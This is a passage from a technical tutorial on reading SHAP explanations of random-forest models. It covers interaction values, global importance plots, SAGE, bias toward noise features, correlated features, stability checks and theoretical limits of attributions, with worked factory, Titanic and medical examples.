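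In a forest, the same feature value can contribute very different amounts to two predictions. Travelling in first class added 0.159 to the man's predicted chance of survival but only 0.025 to the boy's. For the man, first class contributed at least 0.12 in every sampled order, while for the boy its contribution was positive in some orders and negative in others.

A SHAP value near zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. The feature may be close to average, as with the machine at 70 degrees. Its contributions in different orders can also cancel out, according to *Null importance* (2026). For example, the man's fare contributed 0.002 on average, but its contribution in individual orders ranged from −0.032 to +0.070.

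Operators may also mistake a SHAP value for a confidence level. A value of 0.24 for vibration doesn't mean there is a 24% probability that vibration is the problem, and it doesn't show how reliable the model is. A forest trained on slightly different data might assign the same features different values. The waterfall tutorial recommends retraining on bootstrap samples to measure how much the values vary.

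Finally, a SHAP value does not identify a cause. The surgical paper warns that changing a factor would not necessarily change a patient's risk. Painkillers from the pump might slow the gut, or patients with larger operations might be more likely to get a pump. The forest could produce the same predictions and SHAP values in both cases.

Rerunning the forest with a different value shows only how the model responds, so it cannot establish causation. If a technician replaces a faulty vibration sensor and the reading returns to normal, the predicted probability falls by 0.80 although the machine's condition has not changed. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

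### Interaction values

One number per feature cannot show whether two features reinforce each other or duplicate each other. Lundberg and colleagues therefore introduced SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from the effects it shares with others. For two features i and j, the interaction value is

Φᵢⱼ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (2 (n − 1)!) ) × ( v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) )

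The sum runs over all coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. The last bracket measures how much more the two features add together than they add separately. The 2 in the denominator splits this joint effect equally, so Φᵢⱼ and Φⱼᵢ are the same and the full interaction is their sum. Subtracting all of a feature's interaction values from its SHAP value leaves its main effect:

Φᵢᵢ = φᵢ − Σ Φᵢⱼ

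With two features, the sum includes only the empty coalition, which has weight 1/2. In the model that needs both signs, the last bracket is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.32, the joint effect from the first worked example. Each SHAP value of 0.24 splits as before into a main effect of 0.08 and an interaction value of 0.16. In the model that needs only one sign, the bracket is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.58 = −0.32, so each SHAP value of 0.16 is the sum of a main effect of 0.32 and an interaction value of −0.16.

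| Model | Main effect of each feature | Full interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both signs needed | 0.08 | +0.32 | 0.48 |
| either sign enough | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.32 |

If the only background row is a normal machine with low vibration, the two models even have identical waterfall plots. Both plots start at 0.1 and add 0.4 for each feature. But correcting one warning sign ends the alarm in the model where the features' interaction is +0.8, and changes nothing in the model where it is −0.8.

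The tree explainer computes the interaction between features i and j without going through the coalitions one by one. It runs the fast path-dependent algorithm twice, once with j always known and once with j always unknown. The difference between feature i's two SHAP values is the full interaction, which is split equally between the two features. In the factory tree that splits on temperature first, temperature adds 0.40 when the vibration is known and 0.32 when it is unknown, so the full interaction is 0.08 and each feature gets 0.04.

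This interaction is much less than the 0.32 from the interventional calculation, because the choice of value function affects interactions too. Conditional values would even give −0.16 for the same model. The model needs both signs, but each sign makes the other likely in the data, so learning the second one adds less. A negative interaction can therefore mislead readers into concluding that either sign alone is enough if they don't check which value function produced it.

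The explainer repeats the calculation for each feature, so the running time grows from TLD² to TMLD², where M is the number of features. Tolay's forest for network traffic had 39 features, and each ordinary explanation took 140 milliseconds. Running the algorithm twice per feature would take about 11 seconds for one alert and 15 hours for 5,000. General-purpose sampling is far slower. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would have taken more than three years of processor time to compute interaction values for their kidney-disease data, compared with almost two days for ordinary SHAP values.

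Interaction values are worth computing when a developer is investigating a few puzzling cases, such as an alarm that continued after a technician had corrected one of its main contributors. They are less suitable for routine alerts, since 39 features form 741 pairs. They cover only pairs, so the joint effect of three features is spread over several numbers.

If two features interact strongly, a simpler display that combines them in one row may be enough. The *Titanic* chapter warns against separating the contributions of fare and class, because they depend on each other. For the hot machine, the combined row could read "hot and vibrating strongly: +0.48".

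## Reading summary plots of the whole model

Summary plots combine SHAP values from many cases to show a forest's overall behaviour. Developers use them to see which features affect the forest's predictions, and often to decide which features to keep.

### The bar chart

The simplest global plot gives each feature one bar. The bar's length is the feature's mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of its SHAP values over all the cases, ignoring their signs. The table shows the calculation for the factory model, using interventional values with all 100 readings as background data.

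| Readings | Number | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, high vibration | 40 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| hot, low vibration | 10 | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| normal, high vibration | 10 | −0.36 | 0.04 |
| normal, low vibration | 40 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| **mean** | **100** | **0** | **0** |
| **mean absolute value** | **100** | **0.20** | **0.20** |

Temperature therefore moves a typical prediction up or down by 20 percentage points. The ordinary mean of the SHAP values is useless for ranking features, because it is always zero when the explained rows are also the background rows. Explaining machine A against machine B gives the negatives of the values from explaining B against A, so each pair sums to zero.

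The bars depend on the value function. For the tree that splits on temperature first, path-dependent values give bars of 0.26 for temperature and 0.16 for vibration, and the mirror-image tree reverses them. The bars also depend on which cases go into the average. Over the 50 hot machines alone, with the same background data, the interventional bar for vibration grows to 0.26 while the one for temperature stays at 0.20. A fraud team that computes explanations only for its alerts will get a chart of the features that matter among alerts, which may differ from those that matter in the model overall.

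### Beeswarm plots and rare effects

A bar's length doesn't show whether a feature has a small effect on every case or a large effect on a few. Suppose one machine in 100 has a leak, and a leak adds 0.5 to the predicted probability of failure. The leak sensor's SHAP value is 0.495 for the leaking machine and −0.005 for the others, so its bar is about 0.01 long. A feature that moves every prediction by 0.01 has a bar of about the same length, although the leak may be the main reason for one of the alarms.

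A beeswarm plot, which the SHAP literature also calls a summary plot, avoids this problem by showing every case. Each feature has a row, and each case is a dot in that row, placed according to the feature's SHAP value for that case. Dots pile up where they would otherwise overlap. The colour shows the feature's value in that case, from blue for low to red for high. In the factory, the temperature row would have 40 red dots at 0.24, ten red dots at 0.04, 40 blue dots at −0.16 and ten blue dots at −0.36. For a two-class forest, the plot for "healthy" is the mirror image of the plot for "failure", while the bar charts for the two classes are identical.

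In their 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues drew these plots for a model of mortality in the United States. The model, an XGBoost ensemble rather than a random forest, used 79 features of 14,407 people who were examined in the early 1970s and followed for about 20 years. Its output was the logarithm of each person's relative risk of dying at any given time. Age had the longest bar and sex the second longest. Being a man instead of a woman added about 0.6 to the output, which means a risk about 80% higher, roughly the same increase as being seven years older.

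Blood protein had a short bar, but its row in the beeswarm had a long tail of red dots on the right. For a few people, high blood protein was among the strongest reasons for a high predicted risk. Many other medical measurements had similar tails, always on the right. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that there are many ways to die unusually early when a measurement is out of range, but few ways to live unusually long.

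### Dependence plots

A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail. The horizontal axis shows the feature's value and the vertical axis its SHAP value, with one dot per case. If dots with the same feature value are at different heights, the feature's effect depends on other features. Colouring the dots by a second feature can show whether it is one of them.

In a dependence plot for temperature, the hot machines would appear at two heights, 0.24 and 0.04. Colouring them by vibration would show that the machines at 0.24 all have high vibration and those at 0.04 all have low vibration.

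In the mortality model's plot of systolic blood pressure, the predicted risk started to climb between 120 and 140 mmHg, as doctors would expect. At 180 mmHg, the SHAP values ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and colouring the dots by age showed that age explained most of this spread. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people. An ordinary partial dependence plot, which draws the model's average output as a single line, would have hidden this difference.

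Lundberg and colleagues made the same plot for a model that predicted whether the kidneys of patients with chronic kidney disease would fail within four years. The model was trained on 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients. The contribution of blood pressure began to rise at about 125 mmHg, and some of the vertical spread seemed to come from blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Colour gives only a hint of which feature is responsible for the spread, and interaction values are needed to confirm it.

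### Grouping cases by their explanations

Developers can also cluster cases by their SHAP values to find groups with similar explanations. SHAP values are all in the units of the model's output, and a feature that barely affects the output has little effect on the groups. Ordinary clustering on the raw data has to compare years with dollars or degrees, and it doesn't account for which features matter for the prediction.

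In the factory, the model gives 60 machines the same failure probability of 0.1. Clustering by explanation would separate the machines with one normal reading from those with two. Low vibration alone keeps the prediction down for ten machines, and normal temperature alone does so for another ten. A maintenance team might want to watch these 20 machines, because one more abnormal reading would set off the alarm.

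When Lundberg and colleagues clustered the people in the mortality data this way, the groups included people with high blood pressure at an early age, young people with signs of inflammation, and underweight older people. Clustering the raw data did not produce these groups.

For the kidney patients, principal component analysis found the directions in which the explanations varied most. The first direction followed creatinine in the blood, a measure of how well the kidneys filter. The second followed protein in the urine, a sign of kidney damage. Each identified some high-risk patients that the other did not, which supports the medical practice of testing both. These groups are based on the model's explanations, so they would be misleading if the model had learned something false.

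### Impurity and permutation importance

Most random-forest software can rank features globally by impurity importance, often called gain in boosting libraries. Impurity measures how mixed the classes are at a node. With a failure rate of p, the usual Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when all the machines have the same outcome. Each split lowers the average impurity, and the decrease counts toward the importance of the feature used for the split. Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced, measures how much the error grows when one feature's values are shuffled.

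Suppose 42 of the factory's 100 machines fail, as many as the model predicts. The table compares the measures for the tree that splits on temperature first.

| Measure | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|
| mean absolute SHAP value, interventional | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| mean absolute SHAP value, path-dependent | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| share of the total reduction in impurity | 67% | 33% |
| rise in error rate after shuffling | 20 points | 20 points |

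The model uses the two features in the same way, but temperature's impurity importance is twice as high because of its place in the tree. The first split has the higher importance in this tree, but it can have the lower importance in others.

One example is the pair of fever-and-cough trees that Lundberg and colleagues used in 2018 to test Saabas's method. The first tree checks for fever first and gives a risk of 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. The second checks for cough first and gives the same risks, plus 10 points for patients with a cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, and every patient's true risk equals the prediction. The following figures come from applying each measure to the two trees, with squared error as the loss.

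| Measure | First tree: fever | First tree: cough | Second tree: fever | Second tree: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| number of splits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| rise in squared error after shuffling | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| mean absolute SHAP value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Cough matters more in the second tree, but its gain falls from 800 to 625 and its number of splits falls from two to one. Saabas's method also gives cough less credit in the second tree. Permutation importance and the mean absolute SHAP value both rise, as they should.

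The problem is smaller in a forest, where different trees check the features in different orders. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) proved in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* that a forest's impurity importances are Shapley values under some conditions. In ordinary forests, though, some orders are much more common than others.

Lundberg and colleagues also simulated 1,000 data sets with 200 features, only some of which affected the outcome, and checked how many of those each measure ranked at the top. Mean absolute SHAP values ranked more of them at the top than gain or permutation importance did, both for single trees and for ensembles of ten. However, the simulated outcomes involved strong three-way interactions, which favour a method that evaluates features in every combination.

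### Moving the output and improving it

A long bar means that a feature moves the forest's output a lot, but not necessarily that it makes the predictions more accurate. Suppose a forest has learned a meaningless pattern in the machines' paint colours, which raises half of its predictions by 0.05 and lowers the other half by 0.05. Paint colour then has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05. Because these shifts are unrelated to which machines fail, they increase the mean squared error by 0.05², or 0.0025.

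Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a measure of accuracy instead. Their method, SAGE, also uses Shapley values, but the worth of a group of features is the amount by which knowing them reduces the model's average error:

v(S) = error of the average prediction − error when the features in S are known

The features' SAGE values add up to the total reduction in error. In the factory, always predicting 0.42 gives a mean squared error of 0.2436, and the full model lowers it by 0.1536, to 0.09. The two features are symmetrical, so each gets half of that reduction. Paint colour would get −0.0025.

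Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by retraining models on thousands of feature subsets and comparing each model's performance with the total importance of its features. On German credit data, the correlation was 0.96 for both SAGE and permutation importance. It was only 0.26 for ablation, which retrains the model without one feature at a time. On four other data sets, SAGE was the best method or close to it. The test did not include mean absolute SHAP values, so it does not show how much worse a ranking by SHAP bars would be.

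SAGE values also revealed faulty data. When the researchers shifted the month by one in a bank marketing data set, the month's SAGE value dropped sharply. Mean absolute SHAP values are calculated without the true outcomes, so a chart of them cannot show whether a feature has started to make the model's predictions worse.

A feature's SAGE value is the average of its SHAP values for the model's error on individual cases. A dependence plot can show these individual SHAP values. Lundberg and colleagues plotted them against the time of day for their model of how long hospital procedures take. Knowing the time reduced the error most for procedures that started just after 7:30 and 8:30 in the morning, when the hospital scheduled its long elective operations.

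The choice of value function matters for SAGE too. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that the original, conditional definition can credit a feature that the model never uses. An interventional version avoids this, and Covert and colleagues used it as an approximation in their own software.

### Credit for noise

The paint-colour problem is common in random forests. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a forest to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, with passenger ID numbers as a feature. The ID numbers had considerable importance by both impurity importance and SHAP values. Shuffling them before training made little difference, which confirms that they contained no useful information.

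The cause is the way trees choose their splits. A tree can split on sex in only one way, but it can split on an ID number in hundreds of ways, and some of those will separate survivors from victims in the training data by chance. This can happen at many small nodes in a deep tree. When a developer then computes SHAP values for the same training rows, the accidental splits look like real effects. Permutation importance did not have this problem, because it measured the error on rows that each tree had not seen.

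*Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) measured the problem on 2,000 simulated rows with 50 features. Five of the first ten features affected the outcome, and the other 45 were noise. Features had between two and 51 possible values, and those with the most values were all noise. Each measure's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen relevant feature above a randomly chosen noise feature, so guessing would score 0.5. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the test for several SHAP measures.

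| Measure | Score in 2023 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| impurity importance | 0.10 | – |
| permutation importance | 0.65 | – |
| mean absolute SHAP value | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| the same, using only trees that had not seen the row | 0.73 | – |
| shrunk SHAP value, two forests | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| shrunk SHAP value, one forest | – | 0.85 |

Impurity importance did much worse than guessing because it nearly always ranked the noise features with many values higher. SHAP values did better but were still often wrong.

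Using rows that the trees have not seen helps only partly. The forest contains splits on the ID number, so a new passenger's ID also changes the output. In the 2020 paper, Loecher removed the credit that the ID still received by multiplying each SHAP value by the true outcome, 1 or 0, before averaging. Changes in the output that are unrelated to the outcome then cancel out.

The shrunk values in the table use a different correction. Loecher computed each feature's SHAP values twice, once with trees trained on the rows being explained and once with trees that were not. The two sets can come from two forests trained on separate parts of the data, or from a single forest whose trees each leave out some rows. They agree closely for a real feature but hardly agree for noise. The method fits a line that predicts the second set from the first and multiplies the feature's SHAP values by the slope,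 which is close to zero for noise. For one *Titanic* passenger, the ID number was originally the second most important feature, and the correction reduced its contribution to almost nothing.

The two-forest version scored clearly highest in the 2023 test but lowest among the SHAP measures in 2026, when the one-forest version scored highest. Loecher averaged 100 repetitions and Zhu and colleagues only five, so the small differences in the later test may be due to chance. Ordinary SHAP values may have scored higher in the later test because the trees had larger leaves. Loecher's trees could have leaves with a single row, while the general set-up of the 2026 paper required at least five. This would fit with *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019), which found that SHAP's preference for noise features grows with tree depth.

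The evidence supports using held-out rows for global plots and avoiding very small leaves, but it does not yet show which correction is best. Adding a column of random numbers before training is an easy extra test, because any real feature with a shorter bar than the random column is suspect.

As Loecher acknowledged, crediting noise is a mistake only if the plot is read as showing what matters in the real world. The plot correctly shows what the forest responds to, so a long bar for an ID number is a useful warning that the forest has learned something meaningless.

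Zhu and colleagues also offer a way to judge whether the order of two features is reliable. They suppose that a few rows with unknown outcomes are added to the leaves of the trees, and calculate how far the SHAP values could move. A leaf with nine failures among ten machines gives a failure probability of 0.9, but two extra machines could move this to between 0.75 and 0.92. With two extra machines, a leaf with 36 failures among 40 would stay between 0.86 and 0.90.

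They applied this to a decision tree that predicts diabetes. For one patient, the contribution of blood glucose could range in size from 0.133 to 0.141, and that of body mass index from 0.122 to 0.135. The ranges overlap, so either feature could come first, but both were clearly ahead of age, which reached at most 0.073. For forests, features with wide ranges tended to have the SHAP values that varied most when the researchers retrained the model on resampled data, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.92. A chart that puts features with overlapping ranges in the same tier would represent this uncertainty better than a strict ranking.

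### When two features are nearly the same

Suppose the factory installs a second thermometer that always agrees with the first. Half of the forest's trees use one thermometer and half use the other, so the predictions for real machines do not change. The interventional bars do:

| Feature | One thermometer | Two thermometers |
|---|---|---|
| first thermometer | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| second thermometer | – | 0.10 |
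| vibration | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each thermometer gets half the credit, and vibration now looks twice as important as either of them. Machine load, with a bar of 0.15, would also rank above both. With ten thermometers, each bar would shrink to 0.02, and temperature might disappear from a chart of the top ten features.

Permutation importance falls even more. Shuffling one of the two thermometers moves the forest's output only half as far as shuffling the single thermometer did. The squared error rises by 0.04 instead of 0.16, so the two thermometers together get only half of the original importance. Ablation gives each thermometer zero, because a forest retrained without it can use the other. SAGE, as Covert and colleagues define it, always gives perfect copies equal values, even if the model uses only one.

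This matters when developers use the bars to simplify a model. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), practitioners typically discard features with small mean absolute SHAP values. In a factory model that also includes the load, dropping the two features with the shortest bars would remove both thermometers, and therefore all information about temperature. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who showed that the Shapley axioms alone do not make a score suitable for choosing features. It is safer to remove the candidates, retrain the forest and measure its error on new data.

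Grouping the two thermometers gives a bar of 0.20 again, level with vibration. For each machine, the developer adds the thermometers' SHAP values and takes the absolute value of the sum, then averages the results over the machines. The developer has to add the values before removing the signs. If one feature contributes 0.10 and a related one −0.10, their combined effect on that prediction is zero, but adding their separate bars would count it as 0.20.

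Analysts should choose the groups before looking at the ranking, based on either knowledge of the machines or correlations between features. Otherwise they can easily make almost any topic look important by putting enough features into its group. The separate bars are still useful for maintenance because they show how much the forest depends on each thermometer, and so how far its predictions might shift if one failed.

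## Checking an explanation and knowing what it cannot show

The tree explainer returns a SHAP value for every feature even if the developer chose the wrong class or the forest has learned nothing useful. Five checks can catch many of these problems before operators see the explanations. Each check catches only some kinds of error, and even explanations that pass all five have several limits.

### Additivity

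The quickest check is additivity, which means that the base value and the SHAP values should sum to the forest's output. If they don't, either the calculation went wrong or the developer compared the sum with the wrong number. Tolay made the second mistake while comparing intrusion detectors. The forest's sums matched its outputs to the limit of numerical precision, but the first test of the XGBoost model was invalid because it compared values in log-odds with probabilities. A second test in log-odds, on 50 rows, found no error larger than 0.000005.

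Checking the sum does not catch errors that leave the total unchanged. If a developer passes the column names in the wrong order, the plot may show temperature's contribution next to the word "vibration", and the sum is still 0.9. The developer can detect this by including a constant column when training the forest. No tree can split on that column, so its interventional and path-dependent values must be zero, and a nonzero value next to its name means the names are mixed up.

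### Refitting with new seeds

The random seed determines which rows each tree receives and which features it considers at each split. If a developer retrains the forest with a different seed and explains the same cases again, any change in the SHAP values comes from randomness in training.

Correlated features often swap ranks when the model is refitted. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the importances in the model at hand, a stable one is the same for every refit, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order. Suppose the factory has two identical thermometers, and one refit gives the first thermometer the longer bar while another gives it to the second. A complete ranking must put one thermometer first. If the ranking is also stable,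 it must put the same one first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to one of the models.

The gap between the two bars depends on the type of model. In boosting, the first trees use one thermometer to explain much of the signal, which leaves less for the other, so the gap can persist however many trees follow. A forest's trees don't depend on one another, so the shares even out as trees are added. If each of 100 trees used one thermometer at random, a typical result would be 55 to 45, and temperature's bar of 0.20 would divide into 0.11 and 0.09. With 10,000 trees, a typical result would be 5,050 to 4,950, and the bars would be almost equal. But either thermometer would still be equally likely to have the longer bar, so adding trees does not make the order meaningful.

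Caraker and colleagues give only an informal argument for their result on forests, and most of their experiments used boosted trees. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable feature rankings. On a breast-cancer data set, two refits disagreed about the order of a correlated pair up to 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Their remedy is to average the bars over several refits and report a tie when the order is uncertain. With at least five refits, the average difference between two bars is divided by the standard error of that difference, and the features are treated as tied if the result is below 1.96. For example, if the difference averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02 over five refits, the standard error is 0.009 and the ratio is 1.1, so the features are treated as tied. Their formula for the number of refits needed to settle the order is 2.71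 times the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the difference, which gives about 11 in this example.

An operator's alarm comes from the deployed forest, so that forest's own SHAP values are the right ones to show. Averages over refits instead describe what the training procedure tends to produce. Refits can indicate which parts of the explanation depend on chance, but they cannot reveal errors in the training data, because every new forest learns from the same data.

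### Small changes to the input

An operator may lose confidence in an explanation if two almost identical cases with almost identical scores come with different reasons. Tolay tested for this with 50 attack rows and 50 harmless rows. Tolay added noise to nine continuous traffic measurements, typically about 1% of each measurement's interquartile range, and left protocol flags and counts unchanged. A changed row was kept only if the model predicted the same class and the attack probability moved by no more than 0.05. Each original row had up to five accepted variants, and Tolay averaged over these first so that rows with more variants did not count for more.

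| Model | Overlap of the top five features | Rank correlation of all features | Relative change in the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.885 | 0.985 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.866 | 0.981 | 0.162 |
| XGBoost | 0.783 | 0.961 | 0.189 |

The overlap is the number of features on both top-five lists divided by the number on either. Replacing one feature leaves four shared features out of six, an overlap of 0.67. If no change replaced more than one feature, about a third of the changes would have replaced one for the forest, which averaged 0.885, and about two thirds for XGBoost, which averaged 0.783. The forest's 95% confidence interval (0.863 to 0.907) lies entirely above XGBoost's (0.763 to 0.804).

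The forest's explanations were less stable for attacks than for harmless traffic. The overlap was 0.852 for attacks and 0.919 for harmless traffic, and the values changed about three times as much for attacks. Analysts mostly read explanations of suspected attacks, so the lower figure matters more to them. Doubling the noise reduced the forest's overall overlap to 0.859.

Part of XGBoost's disadvantage may come from the units of its SHAP values. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.95 is within Tolay's limit, but in log-odds it is a drop from 4.6 to 2.9. If an XGBoost model is explained in log-odds, its SHAP values have to account for that drop, while a forest's values only have to account for a 0.04 drop in probability.

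Some instability is correct. If many trees split at 80 degrees, the explanation should change when a machine passes that temperature. A stable explanation can also be wrong, since a program that listed the same five features for every row would get a perfect stability score of 1. Tolay cautions that stable SHAP values do not show that the model's reasoning is causal or even sensible.

### Other backgrounds

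For interventional values, the next check is to repeat the calculation with different background rows. Two random samples from the same group of machines should give nearly the same explanation. Suppose the rows are drawn at random from a large log with the same mix of readings as the factory's 100. For the hot machine with high vibration, the SHAP value of 0.24 for temperature has a standard error of about 0.03 with 100 background rows and 0.01 with 1,000. With 100 rows, a difference of only 0.02 between two features' values is too small to rank them reliably.

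Changing the comparison group can change the explanation even when there is no error, as it did for the factory's hot machine. This check can therefore reveal that a sample is too small, but not which comparison the operator needs.

### Removing a feature and retraining

The last check tests whether the model needs a feature that looks important. In Tolay's data, a feature called Number averaged about 10 for harmless traffic and 94 for attacks, and XGBoost's importance measure rated it far above the other features. Tolay removed it and retrained XGBoost on the same 5 million rows. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks the model finds with the share of its alarms that are right, fell only from 0.98560 to 0.98557.

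A single decision tree also did about as well without the Number feature, and its false alarms fell from 0.97% to 0.82%. Other features evidently carried much of the same information. Tolay did not retrain the forest, and the ranking came from XGBoost's built-in importance rather than SHAP values, so the experiment does not show how well SHAP bars for a forest predict the effect of removing a feature.

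A small loss of accuracy after retraining without a feature doesn't mean the original explanation was wrong. The first XGBoost model may have relied heavily on Number, while the second learned to use substitutes. To find out how the deployed model uses a feature, one has to change the feature's value in that model. Retraining is more useful for deciding whether to keep the feature. If accuracy drops sharply without it, the feature may be essential, or it may reveal the outcome, as a repair-order number would if the factory issued one only after a failure.

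### A sound explanation of a useless model

An explanation can pass these checks and still describe a model that nobody should use. In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) found an example in their own water-monitoring data. They recorded 23,688 readings from a probe in a water container and a sensor in the air above it, and combined them with simulated chlorine and turbidity measurements. In the first version of the data set, which also contained synthetic readings, a random forest of 200 trees predicted the water-quality label with 0.9976 accuracy.

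This score meant little because a fixed rule had computed the labels from eight columns that the forest also received as inputs, along with 20 altered copies of four of them. The forest only had to recover the rule's thresholds. The SHAP values revealed this, because temperature, dissolved solids, gas resistance, humidity and their copies accounted for 99.7% of the total importance. Measurements of the air, which do not describe the water, accounted for about 67% of the total.

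The explanation was robust in the respects that mattered for the checks. Switching from path-dependent to interventional SHAP values changed the share of temperature and its copies only from 50.1% to 51.8%, although some individual columns changed rank. A forest retrained without the 20 copies was still 99.0% accurate. The SHAP values correctly described what the forest had learned, but someone who didn't know the labelling rule could not have recognised that what it had learned was useless, and might have concluded that air temperature determines water quality.

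The test was also too easy. The sensors took readings every second or two, so splitting the rows at random put nearly identical consecutive readings in both the training and test data. Neji and colleagues measured the effect on the current version of the data using macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores. A forest using the eight original columns and only real readings scored 0.976 with a random split but 0.341 when the test readings came later than the training readings.

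They then trained another forest to recognise simulated cyber-attacks on the sensors, a task whose labels did not come from the inputs. The test data contained 819 normal periods and 123 with an attack. The forest classified every period as normal, so its macro-F1 was 0.465. The tree explainer could still divide this forest's probabilities into contributions that add up exactly. It is therefore best to test a forest on later data with independently produced labels before explaining it.

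### Shares of the output and importance

Some limits come from the Shapley value itself. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that it is unsuitable as a general measure of importance. Among other things, the paper criticizes additivity, the axiom that lets the tree explainer work on one tree at a time. Game theorists have described this axiom as mathematically convenient but harder to justify than the others, because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning.

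In a model that multiplies features, two features can have the same SHAP value even when the output is far more sensitive to one of them. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero. For a case with the values 10 and 0.1, its output is 1. Knowing only one of the values leaves the expected output at zero, so each feature gets a SHAP value of 0.5. But raising the first feature by 1 increases the output by 0.1, while raising the second by 1 increases it by 10.

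Equal shares are a defensible way to divide the output, but they are a poor guide to which feature to change. Changing the value function does not help, because the features are independent. A forest that had learned the same product would have the same problem.

Another objection is that the values depend on which features someone chooses to count as players. In the original factory model, conditional values give temperature and vibration 0.24 each for the hot machine with high vibration. If the factory adds a second thermometer that always agrees with the first, vibration's value falls to 0.21 and the two thermometers together get 0.27, even though the predictions are the same. Temperature gains credit because at least one thermometer now comes before vibration in two thirds of the orders, up from half.

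Interventional values avoid this if the forest ignores the new thermometer. They also avoid it if each tree uses only one of the two thermometers, because the thermometers' values then add up to the original 0.24. One proposed repair for conditional values considers only certain orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. A thermometer that only repeats another would then get no credit. Kumar and colleagues consider this repair's dependence on causal knowledge a significant limitation.

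They also question comparing a prediction with an average. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, but an average prediction may not belong to any real case. The factory's base value is 0.42, but the model gives every machine either 0.1 or 0.9. Using background data made up of real machines that share the same output avoids this problem.

### Questions about nearby changes

Operators may want to know what would happen if a reading changed slightly. SHAP values cannot reliably answer this, even for a model with a single feature. Suppose the background data contain equal numbers of machines at 60, 80 and 100 degrees, and three models give these failure probabilities:

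| Temperature | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 80 degrees | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 degrees | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Each model has an average output of 0.5, so the SHAP value of temperature for a machine at 80 degrees is zero in all three. Yet heating the machine raises the predicted risk in model A, lowers it in model B and has no effect in model C. The SHAP value can also change when the model's response to heating and cooling around 80 degrees stays the same. If the background also contains as many machines at 40 degrees as at each of the other temperatures, and model A gives them a probability of 0.9, its average output rises to 0.6 and the SHAP value at 80 degrees becomes −0.1.

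Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who sees only the attributions and must choose between two descriptions of how the model responds to a small change, for example whether its output rises or falls. The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness, which is another name for efficiency, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model's output is the sum of separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution that its own effect would get alone.

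For a sufficiently varied class of models, a user who relies on an attribution to decide which of two descriptions fits a model cannot be guaranteed to do better than guessing. Let a be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that fit the first description, and b the lowest over all that fit the second. By the theorem, a + b cannot exceed 1. Tossing a coin reaches this limit (0.5 + 0.5), as does always giving the first answer (1 + 0). The proof changes a model far from the case in question to give its attribution any chosen value, while leaving its behaviour near the case unchanged.

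The theorem does not directly cover random forests, because it assumes that the possible models include continuous piecewise linear functions, whereas a forest's output changes in steps. But a small tree can represent each of the three models in the table, so forests have the same problem. Interventional values satisfy both conditions of the theorem. Conditional and path-dependent values can violate linearity when features are correlated, but they still have the same problem, because all three value functions give the same zeros in the one-feature example.

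Requiring a guarantee for every possible model is arguably too strict. In a linear model, SHAP values do identify the direction of a feature's effect if one knows whether the feature is above or below its average. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve between a quarter and half of the time.

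They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image data sets, then tested whether SHAP could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP's answers were close to guessing in almost all of these tests. On tabular data, simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better. The experiments did not include forests, whose attributions might do better or worse.

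The remedy is again to change the input and rerun the model. In one of their examples with ten features, detecting a sensitive model more than 90% of the time could take about 20,000 evaluations. Checking one feature of a forest is much easier because, with the other features fixed, the output can change only at the thresholds where some tree splits on that feature. One evaluation between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, plus one beyond each end, gives the complete response curve.

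### Features that a prediction does not need

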